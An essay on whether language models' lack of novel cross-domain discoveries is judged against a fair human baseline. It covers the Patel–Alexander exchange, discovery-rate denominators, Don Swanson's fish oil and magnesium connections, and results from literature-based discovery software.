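# Whether the missing discoveries of language models are judged against a fair human baseline

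## The puzzle and the reply that humans rarely do it either

Large language models are computer programs trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. The text covers so much of what people have written that a model can answer questions in almost any field. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why, with all that in memory, the models had not combined two known facts to discover something new. This is the missing-discoveries puzzle. A common reply is that people hardly ever do this either, so critics are holding the models to a standard no human meets. Whether the reply works depends on the human baseline, meaning the rate at which a stated group of people makes such discoveries.

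Models have since solved famous problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. So the question now is whether humans or models find more per person, per attempt and per pair of fields, and how much there was to find.

### The question and its first answers

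In August 2023, Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorized more or less the whole of human knowledge had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He said that even a "moderately intelligent person" with that much in memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see that a medical cure follows.

The puzzle combines an observation, that language models have not made discoveries, with a conditional, that a person who knew as much would have made some. Anyone could in principle check the observation by looking for discoveries. The puzzle depends mostly on the conditional, which concerns a person who has never existed. Without it, the absence of discoveries would be unremarkable, since a library also holds a great deal of knowledge and discovers nothing.

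Patel had in mind a cross-domain connection, a new result that comes from joining facts or methods from two fields whose papers rarely cite each other. His medical case is narrower because it needs no new data or theory, only someone who looks at both fields. Such a find is an easy connection, or "low-hanging fruit" as many writers call it, although it may be easy only after someone has pointed it out.

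Amodei agreed that the models had made no "big" discoveries and attributed this partly to a lack of skill, which he expected to improve as the models grew. He said he had no real answer to why a machine with a better memory than any scientist had not already benefited from it. His best suggestion was that a discovery requires a fairly high level of skill as well as the connection. He thought memory should matter most in biology, where discoveries depend on knowing a great many things, while physics depends more on thinking up a formula. He thought the models of 2023 were close to making such discoveries.

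Patel also posted the question on Twitter. Noah Carl, who wrote about the episode in the magazine *Aporia* in 2025, noticed that most people who replied accepted its premise. The most popular answer came from Eric Michaud, a graduate student at MIT, who speculated that learning the procedures behind higher thought may not be the best strategy for a system trained only to predict human text. When Patel posted the question again in February 2025, Carl offered a counterexample from a study in which Wharton business students competed with AI to think up new products. The AI produced 35 of the 40 best ideas. Carl later decided this was a poor answer. He was right, because a product idea that may never sell is not a scientific finding, and a count of discoveries means little without a definition of what counts as one.

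That same month, the economist Alex Tabarrok returned to the question in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution. In 2023 he had quipped that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he thought this was less clear, and he repeated Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

The quip has a point. A chatbot does nothing until a user types something, and users mostly ask about things they have already noticed. Solving a problem someone has posed takes a different ability from spotting one unaided. If nobody had asked, the lack of discoveries was evidence about the users. But that explanation became less convincing as the number of users grew. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern pointed out that tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and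 thought there ought to be at least some examples of discoveries by then.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, made the sharpest version of the claim early in 2025. Wyeth wrote that models had never done anything important, and that they had proved no theorem anyone cared about, written nothing people would want to read even a year later, and made no novel connection in any area of science. One good case would refute this, so readers went looking for cases. One was a secondhand story in which a model told a chemist stuck on a synthesis what was probably going wrong. Others objected that a few such cases would settle nothing, because a machine that produces enough text will sometimes be right. They wanted to know whether a model could produce insights, and recognize them as insights, as often as a working scientist does. Answering that requires comparing rates, which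 nobody in the discussion had.

### The exchange of April 2025

Patel raised the puzzle again in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 interview with two guests who expected a great deal from AI. Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. They had just released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. This time Patel used a real example, a man who noticed that a lack of magnesium affects the brain in a way that resembles a migraine. He asked why the models had not made a single discovery like that.

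Alexander answered that humans can't do this either. He gave the example of the English words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", which all come from an old root meaning something like luck or occurrence. Fluent speakers know all these words, but hardly any notice the connection until they read about it in an etymological dictionary, and then it seems obvious.

Alexander distinguished between figuring out a connection and checking one. Figuring it out means coming up with the pair of words from everything one knows. Checking means deciding whether a pair that somebody has already proposed is really related. Alexander said that checking can go wrong too, because etymology is full of false friends, words that look related but are not. Still, the checker has two specific words to investigate. Someone who has not noticed the connection would have to pick the pair out of the whole dictionary,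 with no hint that there is anything to find.

Connections also take much longer to check in some fields than in others, which the "hapless" example doesn't show. Anyone can look that word up in a dictionary in a minute, but a proposed cure needs a trial with patients, so a medical connection can go unconfirmed for years after someone notices it.

Patel disagreed with Alexander. He accepted that people lack logical omniscience, meaning that they do not see everything that follows from what they know. He also accepted that the reason is a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. But he said people do sometimes make such connections, and gave the example of David Anthony, the author of *The Horse, the Wheel and Language*. According to Patel, Anthony argued that languages in India and in Europe share inherited words for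 things like "wheel", "cart" and "horse", and that the technologies behind those words are no more than about 6,000 years old. The languages must therefore descend, at least in part, from the speech of one group that lived recently enough to have wheels and need a word for them. Patel said that about a decade later, genetic evidence pointed to such a group, the Yamnaya. He added that Alexander himself draws connections of this sort for a living on his blog, and asked why the models' inability to do so should not count against them.

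The actual history is less neat than the story. Linguists had recognized the Indo-European family since the late eighteenth century, so the wheel words mainly contributed a date, and working out that date requires archaeology as well as vocabulary. The case is therefore a good example of a cross-domain connection but a rather poor example of what memory can do by itself.

Alexander made a similar objection. He said that Anthony was a genius who had thought about the matter for years and had probably at some point heard a few Indian words and a few European words close together. Anthony had not simply seen the answer with all the facts in front of him. On this account, people make discoveries by applying good heuristics, or rules of thumb about what deserves a second look, until they get lucky.

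Alexander also sketched how a model might do something equivalent. A program would go through every combination of words and list the pairs that sound alike. If many words of one type appeared on the list, it would stop to look for a reason. Alexander believed nobody had tried this, and that a first attempt would run into the combinatorial explosion. He compared the problem to chess, where an engine faces an enormous number of possible moves and relies on heuristics to pick the few worth examining. With good enough heuristics, he thought, models might equal humans at the task. A similar method in science, called literature-based discovery, involves searching by hand or by computer for unnoticed connections between published findings. It is much older than language models.

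Kokotajlo instead asked whether anyone had seriously built the surrounding software, whether still larger models would notice more, and above all whether anyone had trained a model to do this. He said that training on text gives only a weak incentive to make connections, and that in his experience this sort of mismatch between training and task often explains why an AI is bad at something. Patel objected that the ability would be worth a lot of money. Kokotajlo replied that a training environment for scientific discoveries would be "really gnarly" to set up, and Patel said this was perhaps a reason to expect slower progress.

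This explanation would hold even if humans made such connections every week, so it doesn't support the claim that humans rarely do. The same is true of a later suggestion by Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics. He told Patel in June 2026 that a model writes by predicting likely continuations, and that a link to a distant field is an unlikely one. If either explanation is right, the models of 2025 had a fixable defect in noticing connections, however often humans make them.

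Patel argued that if general intelligence is all the models lack to make these connections, the gains should be enormous once they have it, because they will also have a memory of everything humans have written. Those gains should be larger than any human could achieve, even in principle. Kokotajlo conceded that *AI 2027* hardly took this into account.

The argument somewhat weakens the baseline reply, because the reply can be read in two ways that lead to opposite predictions. People may fail to make connections because there are few to make, in which case a brilliant machine with total recall will not find many either. Or there may be plenty, and people fail because they cannot search so large a space. A machine that searches better should then find many, and its failure to do so by 2025 needed an explanation. Alexander's remarks about heuristics fit the second reading better, but people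 who repeat the short version, that humans can't do it either, often sound as though they mean the first.

### Three claims inside the reply

It helps to take the reply apart, because evidence for one piece of it can leave the others untouched.

1. Well-read humans make few such discoveries. This is a claim about how often people who know both halves of a connection go on to join them.
2. Easy connections are scarce. This is a claim about the published literature, and it would be true or false even if nobody ever looked.
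3. Models do no worse than comparable experts, meaning people who work on the same problems under similar conditions.

The reply usually infers the third claim from the first, but the inference is weak. If people rarely connect what they know, a model's failure to do so doesn't count against it, as long as its chances were about as good as theirs. However, Patel's point was that a model's memory should give it much better chances. The inference therefore also needs the premise that the extra memory helped little, either because there was not much to find (the second claim) or because nobody had set the models to look.

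The first claim can also be true while the second is false. That would be the most interesting outcome, since it would mean that many easy connections remain unmade because hardly anyone is in a position to see them. In March 2026, Patel asked the mathematician Terence Tao a similar question, whether applying every known technique to every open problem would add hugely to human knowledge or not very much. Tao said the data to answer it fully did not exist yet.

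### Why the choice of denominator decides the answer

A rate of discovery is the number of discoveries divided by something, such as people, years, problems attempted, pairs of fields examined, or money. Writers who argue about the puzzle seldom say which denominator they mean, and changing it can reverse the verdict.

A person who knows three fields, say chemistry, geology and law, can look for connections between three pairs of fields. With n fields there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each field pairs with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. A reader with 300 fields therefore has 300 × 299 / 2, or 44,850, pairs, which is nearly fifteen thousand times as many pairs from a hundred times as many fields.

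The yield per pair is the share of examined pairs that hold a real, new and useful connection. The expected number of discoveries is the number of pairs examined multiplied by that yield. The two yields in the table below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Fields known | Pairs | Expected finds at a yield of 1 in 1,000 | Expected finds at a yield of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.000003 |
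| 30 | 435 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 45 | 0.04 |

At the higher yield, about one in 333 of the people in the top row ever finds anything, and at the lower yield about one in 333,000 does. In both cases, an observer who asks well-read acquaintances will conclude that humans hardly ever make such discoveries. But a reader of all 300 fields, in the bottom row, should make about 45 discoveries at the higher yield and most likely none at the lower.

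A low rate of discovery per person therefore resolves the puzzle only if one also shows that the yield per pair of fields is low, or that hardly anybody, human or model, examines many pairs. The second possibility is easy to overlook. Having 300 fields in memory increases what a search across them could find, but it does not mean that anyone has compared them. A model that answers ten questions, each within one field, has examined no pairs.

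The sum is crude because it treats every pair as equally promising, when some fields have more to offer each other than others do. It also ignores how people choose their fields. Covering 44,850 pairs with people who know three fields each would take at least 14,950 people, and that number would be enough only if no two of them covered the same pair. In practice many people choose the same combinations, so thousands know both physics and mathematics, while perhaps nobody alive knows both soil science and Byzantine law. A connection can also be new only once, so the models, which arrived late, can make only the new connections that earlier searchers missed.

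Counting pairs of fields is also too coarse, because the connections are between facts. If each of the 300 fields has a thousand facts, every pair of fields contains a million pairs of facts, or about 45 billion in total. Checking them at one cent each would cost about $450 million. Gwern proposed a search of roughly this kind, in which a model draws two concepts at random and looks for a link between them, and a second model discards the dull results. He wrote that the search would be expensive because almost all combinations are useless, and guessed that it might multiply the cost of using a model by as much as twenty. He called this a "daydreaming tax" and doubted that many users would pay it for an occasional insight. If he is right, discoveries are scarce in ordinary use because users weren't willing to pay for the search, and their scarcity is weak evidence about how many connections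 there are.

The number of attempts is an equally unreliable denominator. Tao told Patel that AI had helped solve about fifty of the roughly 1,100 problems on a list of Erdős's questions. He also described sweeps, which run a model over a whole list of open problems and count the failures as well as the successes. In these systematic studies, a given tool solved perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the problems it tried. The two figures are compatible, but people see the successes on social media and not the failures. The numerator needs care too, because some apparent discoveries are results already in the literature that someone presents as new.

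Discoveries can also be counted per year, regardless of who made them. In *Q* (2026), METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, accepts Patel's complaint as a fair description of the year before and then asks whether the world as a whole now discovers things faster. The answer varies by field. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used data transfer program, disclosed 9 security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by 24 June. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though METR found that harder to measure. Records for making algorithms more efficient showed no clear change. These figures mix human and machine work and don't count failed attempts. METR suggests that security may have pulled ahead simply because people spent so much money on it, and the figures don't show whether a field with more discoveries per year also has more per dollar.

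### Two different humans

The "human" in the human baseline can mean two different people. One is the actual expert, who knows a field or two well, forgets most of what she reads and has a few decades to work in. The other is the person in Patel's conditional, who has ordinary intelligence but remembers everything ever written. Evidence about the first does not necessarily apply to the second. For example, if real biologists rarely find cures by combining two literatures, that may be because no biologist has read both.

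Alexander's examples of related words are direct evidence against the assumption in Patel's conditional that memory alone produces connections. Ordinary speakers are in the position of the imagined human for a few thousand common words, because they have the complete set in memory, yet they don't notice how the words are related. This evidence may not apply where people have a reason to look for connections. Speakers gain nothing by spotting that "happy" and "perhaps" share a root, so they don't look, whereas a doctor with a patient in pain has every reason to look.

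The imagined human would also need about 123 years to examine all 44,850 pairs of fields at one pair a day. Even someone with perfect recall would leave most of the pairs unexamined at the end of a career, so in his conditional Patel implicitly assumes a person with a very long life or a very good sense of where to look. Lack of time doesn't explain the missing discoveries of models, since a company can run many copies at once. A thousand copies, each taking one pair a day, would finish in 45 days. Patel emphasized this in his conversation with Tao, saying that once models reach a given level of skill, they can apply it to every problem within reach of that level, which no group of people can do.

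The two baselines suit different purposes, and a model could easily beat actual experts yet find far less than an imagined human with its memory should have found. Deciding whether to give a research problem to a model or a person requires comparing the model with experts on the same problem, and accounting for who chose the problem and who checked the result. METR warns that even a very plain instruction to a model can hide that sort of expertise. The imagined human is needed to judge whether the models of 2023 lacked an ability, or how much undiscovered knowledge the existing literature contains, but we can make that comparison only indirectly, through the yield per pair.

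## Don Swanson: one reader who looked for missed connections

The man in Patel's magnesium example was Don Swanson, and his is the best documented case of a human making the kind of discovery expected of models. According to the University of Chicago's obituary, *Don R. Swanson, information science pioneer, 1924-2012* (2012), he earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley in 1952 and worked as a computer systems analyst before becoming dean of Chicago's library school in 1963. There he studied how computers could retrieve documents. From 1986 to 2006, though he was not a doctor, he published connections he had found by reading other people's medical papers.

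### Undiscovered public knowledge

Swanson looked for what he called "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from published findings but that nobody has drawn in print because the findings belong to separate specialties. He reviewed the first ten years of the search with Neil Smalheiser, a medical researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996). They blamed the way scientists cope with a growing literature. When a specialty gets too large to follow, scientists split it into smaller ones that they can keep up with. The number of possible links between specialties then grows much faster than the number of papers.

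Swanson and Smalheiser admitted that nobody can know whether some doctor has already thought of a link, so they checked only the printed record. Under that rule, a connection counts as undiscovered even if a hundred clinicians have thought of it. Publication counts may therefore underestimate how many connections people notice.

The method, now usually called the A-B-C model, joins two published claims through a shared middle term, B. In Swanson's first case, A was dietary fish oil and one of several Bs was blood viscosity, or thickness. C was Raynaud's disease, in which cold or emotional upset cuts off blood flow to the fingers.

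1. Fish oil can make blood less viscous (A to B).
2. Some patients with Raynaud's have abnormally viscous blood (B to C).
3. Fish oil might therefore help patients with Raynaud's (A to C).

The third step is a guess. Thick blood could be a side effect of the disease, in which case thinning it would not help the fingers, or the oil's effect could be too small to matter. Swanson and Smalheiser acknowledged this. They said they wanted to point out an association worth investigating, and they usually looked for several middle terms so that the case did not depend on one.

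Swanson also needed evidence that nobody had already connected the two literatures. He compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients, and reported that no trail of citations connected the two sets. His general test was that neither literature should cite the other, and that other papers should seldom or never cite both. The test is sensible but indirect, since a person can read both literatures without citing them together.

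### What he published

Two accounts differ on how Swanson found his first connection. Eugene Garfield, who founded the company behind the Science Citation Index, described a planned search for an unknown cure in *Linking literatures* (1994), an essay that Clarivate now publishes. *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science* (Aamot, 2014) reports that the discovery was an accident, citing a 1997 article by Swanson and Smalheiser. The second account is more credible because Swanson co-wrote its source. He began searching deliberately only after he had found the fish oil connection by chance.

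Garfield's description fits Swanson's later searches better. Swanson would start with a disease, note which index headings repeatedly appeared with it, and then look for titles about things that affect the subjects of those headings. He used a citation search to check whether the two literatures already cited each other. Aamot adds that the work meant reading hundreds of papers, which is why Swanson later built a program, Arrowsmith, to help.

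The first seven of the nine connections in the table come from Swanson and Smalheiser's review. The one involving viruses comes from Bekhuis (2006), *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, and the one involving athletes comes from the essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*

| Year | Suggested connection | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Fish oil may help people with Raynaud's disease | Swanson |
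| 1988 | Magnesium deficiency may play a part in migraine | Swanson |
| 1990 | Arginine taken by mouth may raise blood levels of somatomedin C, a growth factor | Swanson |
| 1994 | Magnesium in the diet may affect neurologic disease | With Smalheiser |
| 1995 | Indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, may worsen thinking in Alzheimer's patients | With Smalheiser |
| 1995 | Antioxidant activity may explain why estrogen seems to protect against Alzheimer's | With Smalheiser |
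| 1996 | Phospholipases, a family of enzymes, may help regulate sleep | With Smalheiser |
| 2001 | Some viruses have properties that would suit them for use as weapons | With Smalheiser |
| 2006 | Inflammation may link endurance sport to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | Swanson |

Not all of these are cross-domain connections. Swanson and Smalheiser write in their abstract that all seven of theirs join literatures that did not interact, but later in the paper they say that the literatures in both Alzheimer's pairs already did. Doctors had evidence that indomethacin and estrogen might protect against the disease, and Swanson and Smalheiser added a possible drawback to indomethacin and a possible mechanism for estrogen.

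Similarly, Finnish researchers had already reported in 1998 that atrial fibrillation was more common among veteran orienteers than among other men, so Swanson's contribution was an explanation. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* says that clinical trials confirmed this explanation, along with his ideas about fish oil and magnesium. Trials can't have confirmed the explanation for the athletes, because no one would randomly assign volunteers to years of overtraining.

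### The fish oil trial

Fish oil is the clearest success on the list. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew which. Some patients had primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, and others had secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease. The doctors exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop.

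After six weeks the median time in the fish oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Patients can improve for other reasons, so the comparison with olive oil is more informative. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the doctors could no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. In the coldest water, blood pressure in the fingers was also 32 millimetres of mercury higher with fish oil. DiGiacomo and colleagues concluded that fish oil helps in primary Raynaud's but not in secondary Raynaud's.

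The reported p-value for the difference between five of 11 and one of nine was 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, but Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives about 0.16. If fish oil did nothing, a split at least that unlikely would turn up about one time in six. The finger pressures are stronger evidence (p = 0.02). Still, one trial of 32 people, with a benefit in only one type of patient, makes the idea plausible but doesn't establish it. Fish oil has not become a standard treatment for Raynaud's, which doctors today treat mainly by keeping patients warm and prescribing drugs that widen the blood vessels.

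In a letter to an information science journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (1989), Swanson was quick to present the trial as support for his view that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. But DiGiacomo and colleagues explained their trial by the effect of these fatty acids on blood vessels starved of oxygen, and their summary doesn't mention Swanson. If they had the idea independently, the trial still supports his hypothesis, but specialists were also close to making the connection without him.

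Ronald Kostoff, who worked on a rival version of the method, thought researchers had more or less connected fish oil to Raynaud's already. Kostoff (2008), in *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?*, points to papers from the late 1970s and early 1980s on fish oil for thrombosis, hardened arteries and peripheral vascular disease (disease of the blood vessels outside the heart and brain). None of them mentions Raynaud's, but doctors commonly class it as a peripheral vascular disease, and Kostoff asked how big a step remained.

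The objection is fair but not decisive. One of the papers Kostoff cites measured how these fatty acids affect blood viscosity in healthy volunteers. That effect is the first half of Swanson's argument, which he never claimed as his own. Kostoff concluded only that fish oil may or may not have been a discovery, depending on how broadly one defines the Raynaud's literature. This makes connections hard to count, because linking fish oil to Raynaud's is a discovery if the fields are defined narrowly but a routine extension within a single field if they are defined broadly.

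### Magnesium was already in print

Swanson's 1988 article on migraine described eleven indirect connections between migraine and magnesium. One was based on spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that travels across the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit this wave, which may be involved in migraine. Others were based on epilepsy, the tone of the blood vessels and type A personality.

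But the link between magnesium and migraine was not new, and the best witness to this is Swanson himself. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, an unfinished article that a journal published when he was too ill to complete it, goes through the earlier reports:

- In 1967 K. H. Simon wrote that an injection of magnesium glutamate had ended migraine attacks. This took up six sentences in a book on magnesium.
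- In 1973 H. Vosgerau published a German article on ten patients whose attacks stopped quickly and consistently after the same treatment.
- In 1985 B. M. Altura proposed that magnesium might work against migraine by blocking calcium, and A. C. Jain and colleagues measured magnesium in the blood and spinal fluid of migraine patients.

Other scientists cited Vosgerau's article only twice in fifteen years and never cited the two 1985 papers. As late as 1987, a search of Medline, the main medical database, for titles containing both "magnesium" and "migraine" found only Vosgerau's article. Swanson openly discussed these reports in his 1988 article. Over the next ten years, the three journal articles received about 57 citations, and all but two of the citing papers also cited Swanson. His explanation was that doctors in 1973 knew too little about how magnesium could affect migraine, and that eleven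 possible pathways later gave them a reason to take the connection seriously.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen tells this story more generously. A passage from his book *Reinventing Discovery*, quoted in the forum post *The promise of connected science*, describes the suggestions in the earlier papers as tentative and mostly made in passing. That fits Simon's six sentences, but Vosgerau devoted a whole article to the treatment. Patel's version leaves out the earlier papers, which makes Swanson's work look like a new discovery when it was partly the recovery of an overlooked one. Vosgerau had found the treatment by trying it on patients. Swanson added an argument for why it might work and got people to read Vosgerau.

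A connection can be missing from medicine because nobody has made it, or because somebody made it and was ignored, as Vosgerau was. A machine could produce a thousand sound connections and have them ignored too.

The evidence on whether magnesium works against migraine is mixed. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote in 1996 that more than 12 groups had since found low magnesium in migraine patients or a good response to supplements. In 1994, Garfield had reported at least eight. Both refer to the same 1993 article by Swanson, so the tally is his own, and it combines two different kinds of evidence. Low magnesium in patients could be a result of migraine, and only a controlled trial can show that supplements help.

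Two such trials appeared in Germany in 1996, with conflicting results. Peikert and colleagues gave 81 patients magnesium or a placebo for 12 weeks, and by the last month attacks had fallen by about 42 percent with magnesium and 16 percent with the placebo. Pfaffenrath and colleagues tested a different magnesium salt on 69 patients and found no difference, with ten patients responding in each group. In 2012 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine, which is below their highest rating.

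### How he chose where to look

Swanson had Raynaud's syndrome, frequent migraines and chronic atrial fibrillation. He was also a keen runner until 2007, when the fibrillation led to a series of strokes that ended his running and his research. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, which takes these details from a later memoir by Smalheiser, concludes that his choices of topic were highly personal. Three of the four connections he published alone concern an illness of his own.

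The essay describes the method as a way of gathering evidence for hunches. That is partly right, but an illness supplies only one end of a connection. Swanson once calculated that the 9,284 diseases and 32,726 substances listed in the index of medical terms in 2002 make about 304 million pairs. A reader who checked one pair a day would need more than 800,000 years. A reader interested only in migraine would still have 32,726 substances to check, which would take about 90 years, so Swanson must also have been good at guessing which ones were worth checking.

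Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, ranked candidates by how many intermediate links they shared with each disease. Magnesium came 166th for migraine and fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's, so Swanson would have had to read about many other candidates first if he had worked down those lists.

Late in life Swanson drew diseases and substances at random instead of choosing them himself. After he discarded terms that were unsuitable for searching, 47 diseases and 18 substances were left, and he looked at all 846 pairs. For each pair he searched for papers from 1965 to 1987 that linked the two and that other scientists had mostly ignored. Five pairs, or about 0.6 percent, had at least one such paper. This is the closest he came to measuring how often a pair yields a discovery, but it only measures how often a pair has a mostly ignored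 paper. He never found out whether the ignored papers were right, and some were not about treating a disease.

### One reader's rate

Swanson's nine connections between 1986 and 2006 come to 0.45 a year. The rate is lower under stricter standards. He published four of the nine alone, which is 0.2 a year. Only two, fish oil and magnesium, are backed by placebo-controlled trials in this report, which is 0.1 a year, and the magnesium connection was in print before he started. A full-time reader might have done better, since Swanson also spent these years developing software.

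Even the low figure is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that humans can't do this. Fish oil was an easy connection, and Swanson, a physicist with access to a medical database, found it by reading. He had to look up what Patel's imagined human would remember, so a large memory is not strictly necessary. It helped that he had the diseases in question and was willing to read hundreds of papers about them.

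A contributor to the forum thread on *The promise of connected science* asked why, if there is so much to find, nobody else is getting rich from it. Addressing his own field, Kostoff argued similarly that when many researchers work on a substance, at least one or two should have seen a promising use for it, so silence in the literature may mean that the idea is bad. Vosgerau's article is something of a counterexample, since someone did see the use and the field still stayed silent. Another explanation is that almost nobody else was looking. Bekhuis quotes two researchers who wrote in 1996, ten years after the fish oil article, that no other investigators had reported experiments to confirm, refute or extend Swanson's work.

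Swanson's record therefore shows only that medicine in the 1980s contained a few easy connections that specialists had missed or ignored, and that one determined reader found a handful in twenty years. To estimate how many more remained, we would need to know how many pairs he examined and dropped, but his list contains only the ones he thought worth publishing.

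## Computer searches of the medical literature: how many easy connections were left

Swanson read hundreds of papers to find a single connection. A computer can search the titles and abstracts of the whole medical literature, so the programs that grew out of his work should give a better idea of how many easy connections he left. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and two other practitioners counted 1,928 publications on literature-based discovery by October 2021. Yet the field has produced few confirmed discoveries. Either few easy connections remained, or the programs ranked their candidates badly and hardly anyone tested them.

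### Open and closed search

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) covers 176 papers and describes two kinds of search. An open search starts from one subject, such as migraine, and looks for anything that shares a middle term with it. A closed search starts from two subjects, such as migraine and magnesium, and looks for middle terms that might join them. Patel's puzzle is about open search, because a closed search only helps someone who already suspects a connection.

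An open search has far more candidates than anyone can test. Pyysalo, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *LION LBD*, described a program for cancer researchers that covers nearly 27 million titles and abstracts. It recognizes 194,693 distinct things, including diseases, chemicals, genes and mutations. The number of pairs is:

194,693 × 194,692 / 2 ≈ 18.95 billion

About 12.8 million of these pairs, less than a tenth of one percent, already appear together in the literature. If a thousand laboratories each tested one of the remaining pairs every day, they would need almost 52,000 years to test them all.

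Requiring a shared middle term removes fewer pairs than one might expect. Papers mention thousands of subjects alongside p53, a protein that cancer researchers study heavily, so two subjects with little else in common may both be linked to it. One of the team's open searches returned 137,522 candidates, or 71 percent of everything in the database. No closed search in the same tests returned more than 425. *Seeking Informativeness in Literature Based Discovery* (Preiss, 2014) similarly notes that without filtering, these programs produce a vast amount of supposed hidden knowledge, much of it noise.

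A program's usefulness therefore depends on how well it ranks candidates. Most programs rank a candidate by how many middle terms it shares with the starting subject, or by how often it appears in print with those terms. Pyysalo and colleagues tried 48 combinations of scoring rules on five connections that Swanson had published, some of them with Smalheiser. For each connection, they gave the program only papers from at least five years earlier. The median position of the right answer was fifth with the best combination and 41,837th with the worst.

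More refined statistics don't always help. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Wren's more elaborate measure moved fish oil down from 1,025th to 1,512th on the list for Raynaud's. A designer who already knows the answer can pick whichever rule finds it, so finding old discoveries again is weak evidence that a program will find new ones.

### Mostly known results

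Repeating old discoveries is nevertheless the most common test in the field, according to Thilakaratne and colleagues, which makes it hard to tell how many new discoveries there have been. Lardos, Aghaebrahimian and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Literature-based Discovery for Natural Products Research*, searched for biomedical studies that reported literature-based discoveries and found 57. They sorted the contents into 91 use cases, each a single predicted relationship or a group of similar ones. Sixteen concerned new uses for existing drugs.

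The figure of 91 sounds respectable, but Lardos and colleagues counted any predicted relationship as a discovery. Many of the 91 were known relationships that researchers had recovered on purpose, to show that a method worked. The reviewers then looked more closely at natural products, such as plant compounds and animal venoms. Among the six substances that came up most often, they found only three cases that nobody had reported before:

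- Curcumin, a compound in turmeric, might help with diseases of the retina, Crohn's disease and disorders of the spinal cord.
- Several cancer drugs might interact with supplements such as ginseng, grape seed extract and vitamin E.
- The cancer drug docetaxel might affect interleukin-1, a signalling protein of the immune system.

Even three may be too many, because the curcumin predictions were rediscoveries. Kostoff had checked them 14 years earlier. The program that made them used data up to November 2003, but he found two papers from 2002 that proposed curcumin for multiple sclerosis and for inflammatory bowel disease, which includes Crohn's. Another 2002 paper suggested it for a form of diabetic retinal disease. More than 2,300 papers dealt with curcumin, over a fifth of them with its effect on inflammation, so Kostoff thought it unlikely that researchers had overlooked any major inflammatory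 disease.

Pyysalo and colleagues were looking for new test cases, but their selection gives a rough idea of how many real discoveries begin as easy connections. They looked through leading journals from 2006 to 2016 and chose 50 cancer discoveries that formed a chain from A through B to C. Only 16 of these were chains whose two halves had each already appeared in at least 100 papers, while few or no papers mentioned A and C together. Experts on the team then removed the cases that seemed too obvious or not novel enough, which left five.

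On this evidence, about one in ten of the 50 discoveries could have come from someone who combined well-known facts. The share among all cancer discoveries is probably lower, because the team chose cases that looked like chains. But requiring 100 papers for each half excludes connections that depend on a single neglected article. Five cases are also very few, and a hint may seem clearer in hindsight than it did at the time.

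### Few predictions reached a laboratory

Smalheiser and colleagues estimated that the main research groups and a few others had published roughly 25 specific hypotheses. The field produced about one hypothesis for every 77 publications because most of its researchers were computer and information scientists who wrote about methods. The essay says only that "some" of the 25 have been tested and confirmed. Besides fish oil and magnesium, three cases are documented well enough to assess.

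- Wren and colleagues predicted that chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug, might slow a harmful enlargement of the heart, and in mice it did. Kostoff objected that the drug can disturb the rhythm of the heart. Two specialists told him there was not enough evidence to pursue it in people.
- Pyysalo and colleagues used a closed search to ask whether arsenic raises levels of a protein called autotaxin. No paper mentioned the two together, but the program suggested six genes that might connect them. An experiment on cells confirmed the effect. The researchers had supplied both ends of the connection themselves.
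- In early 2020 the company BenevolentAI searched for a drug against severe COVID-19, using a network of facts that it had partly extracted from papers. It narrowed 378 candidates to six within two days and chose baricitinib, an arthritis drug.

The baricitinib case appears in *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), an overview by Elicit, a company that makes an AI research tool. After a clinical trial, American regulators authorized the drug for emergency use in November 2020. Elicit describes the benefit as large, but the median recovery time in the trial fell only from eight days to seven. Baricitinib is still the field's most useful result so far. It was also a posed problem, because medical researchers were already looking for a COVID-19 drug.

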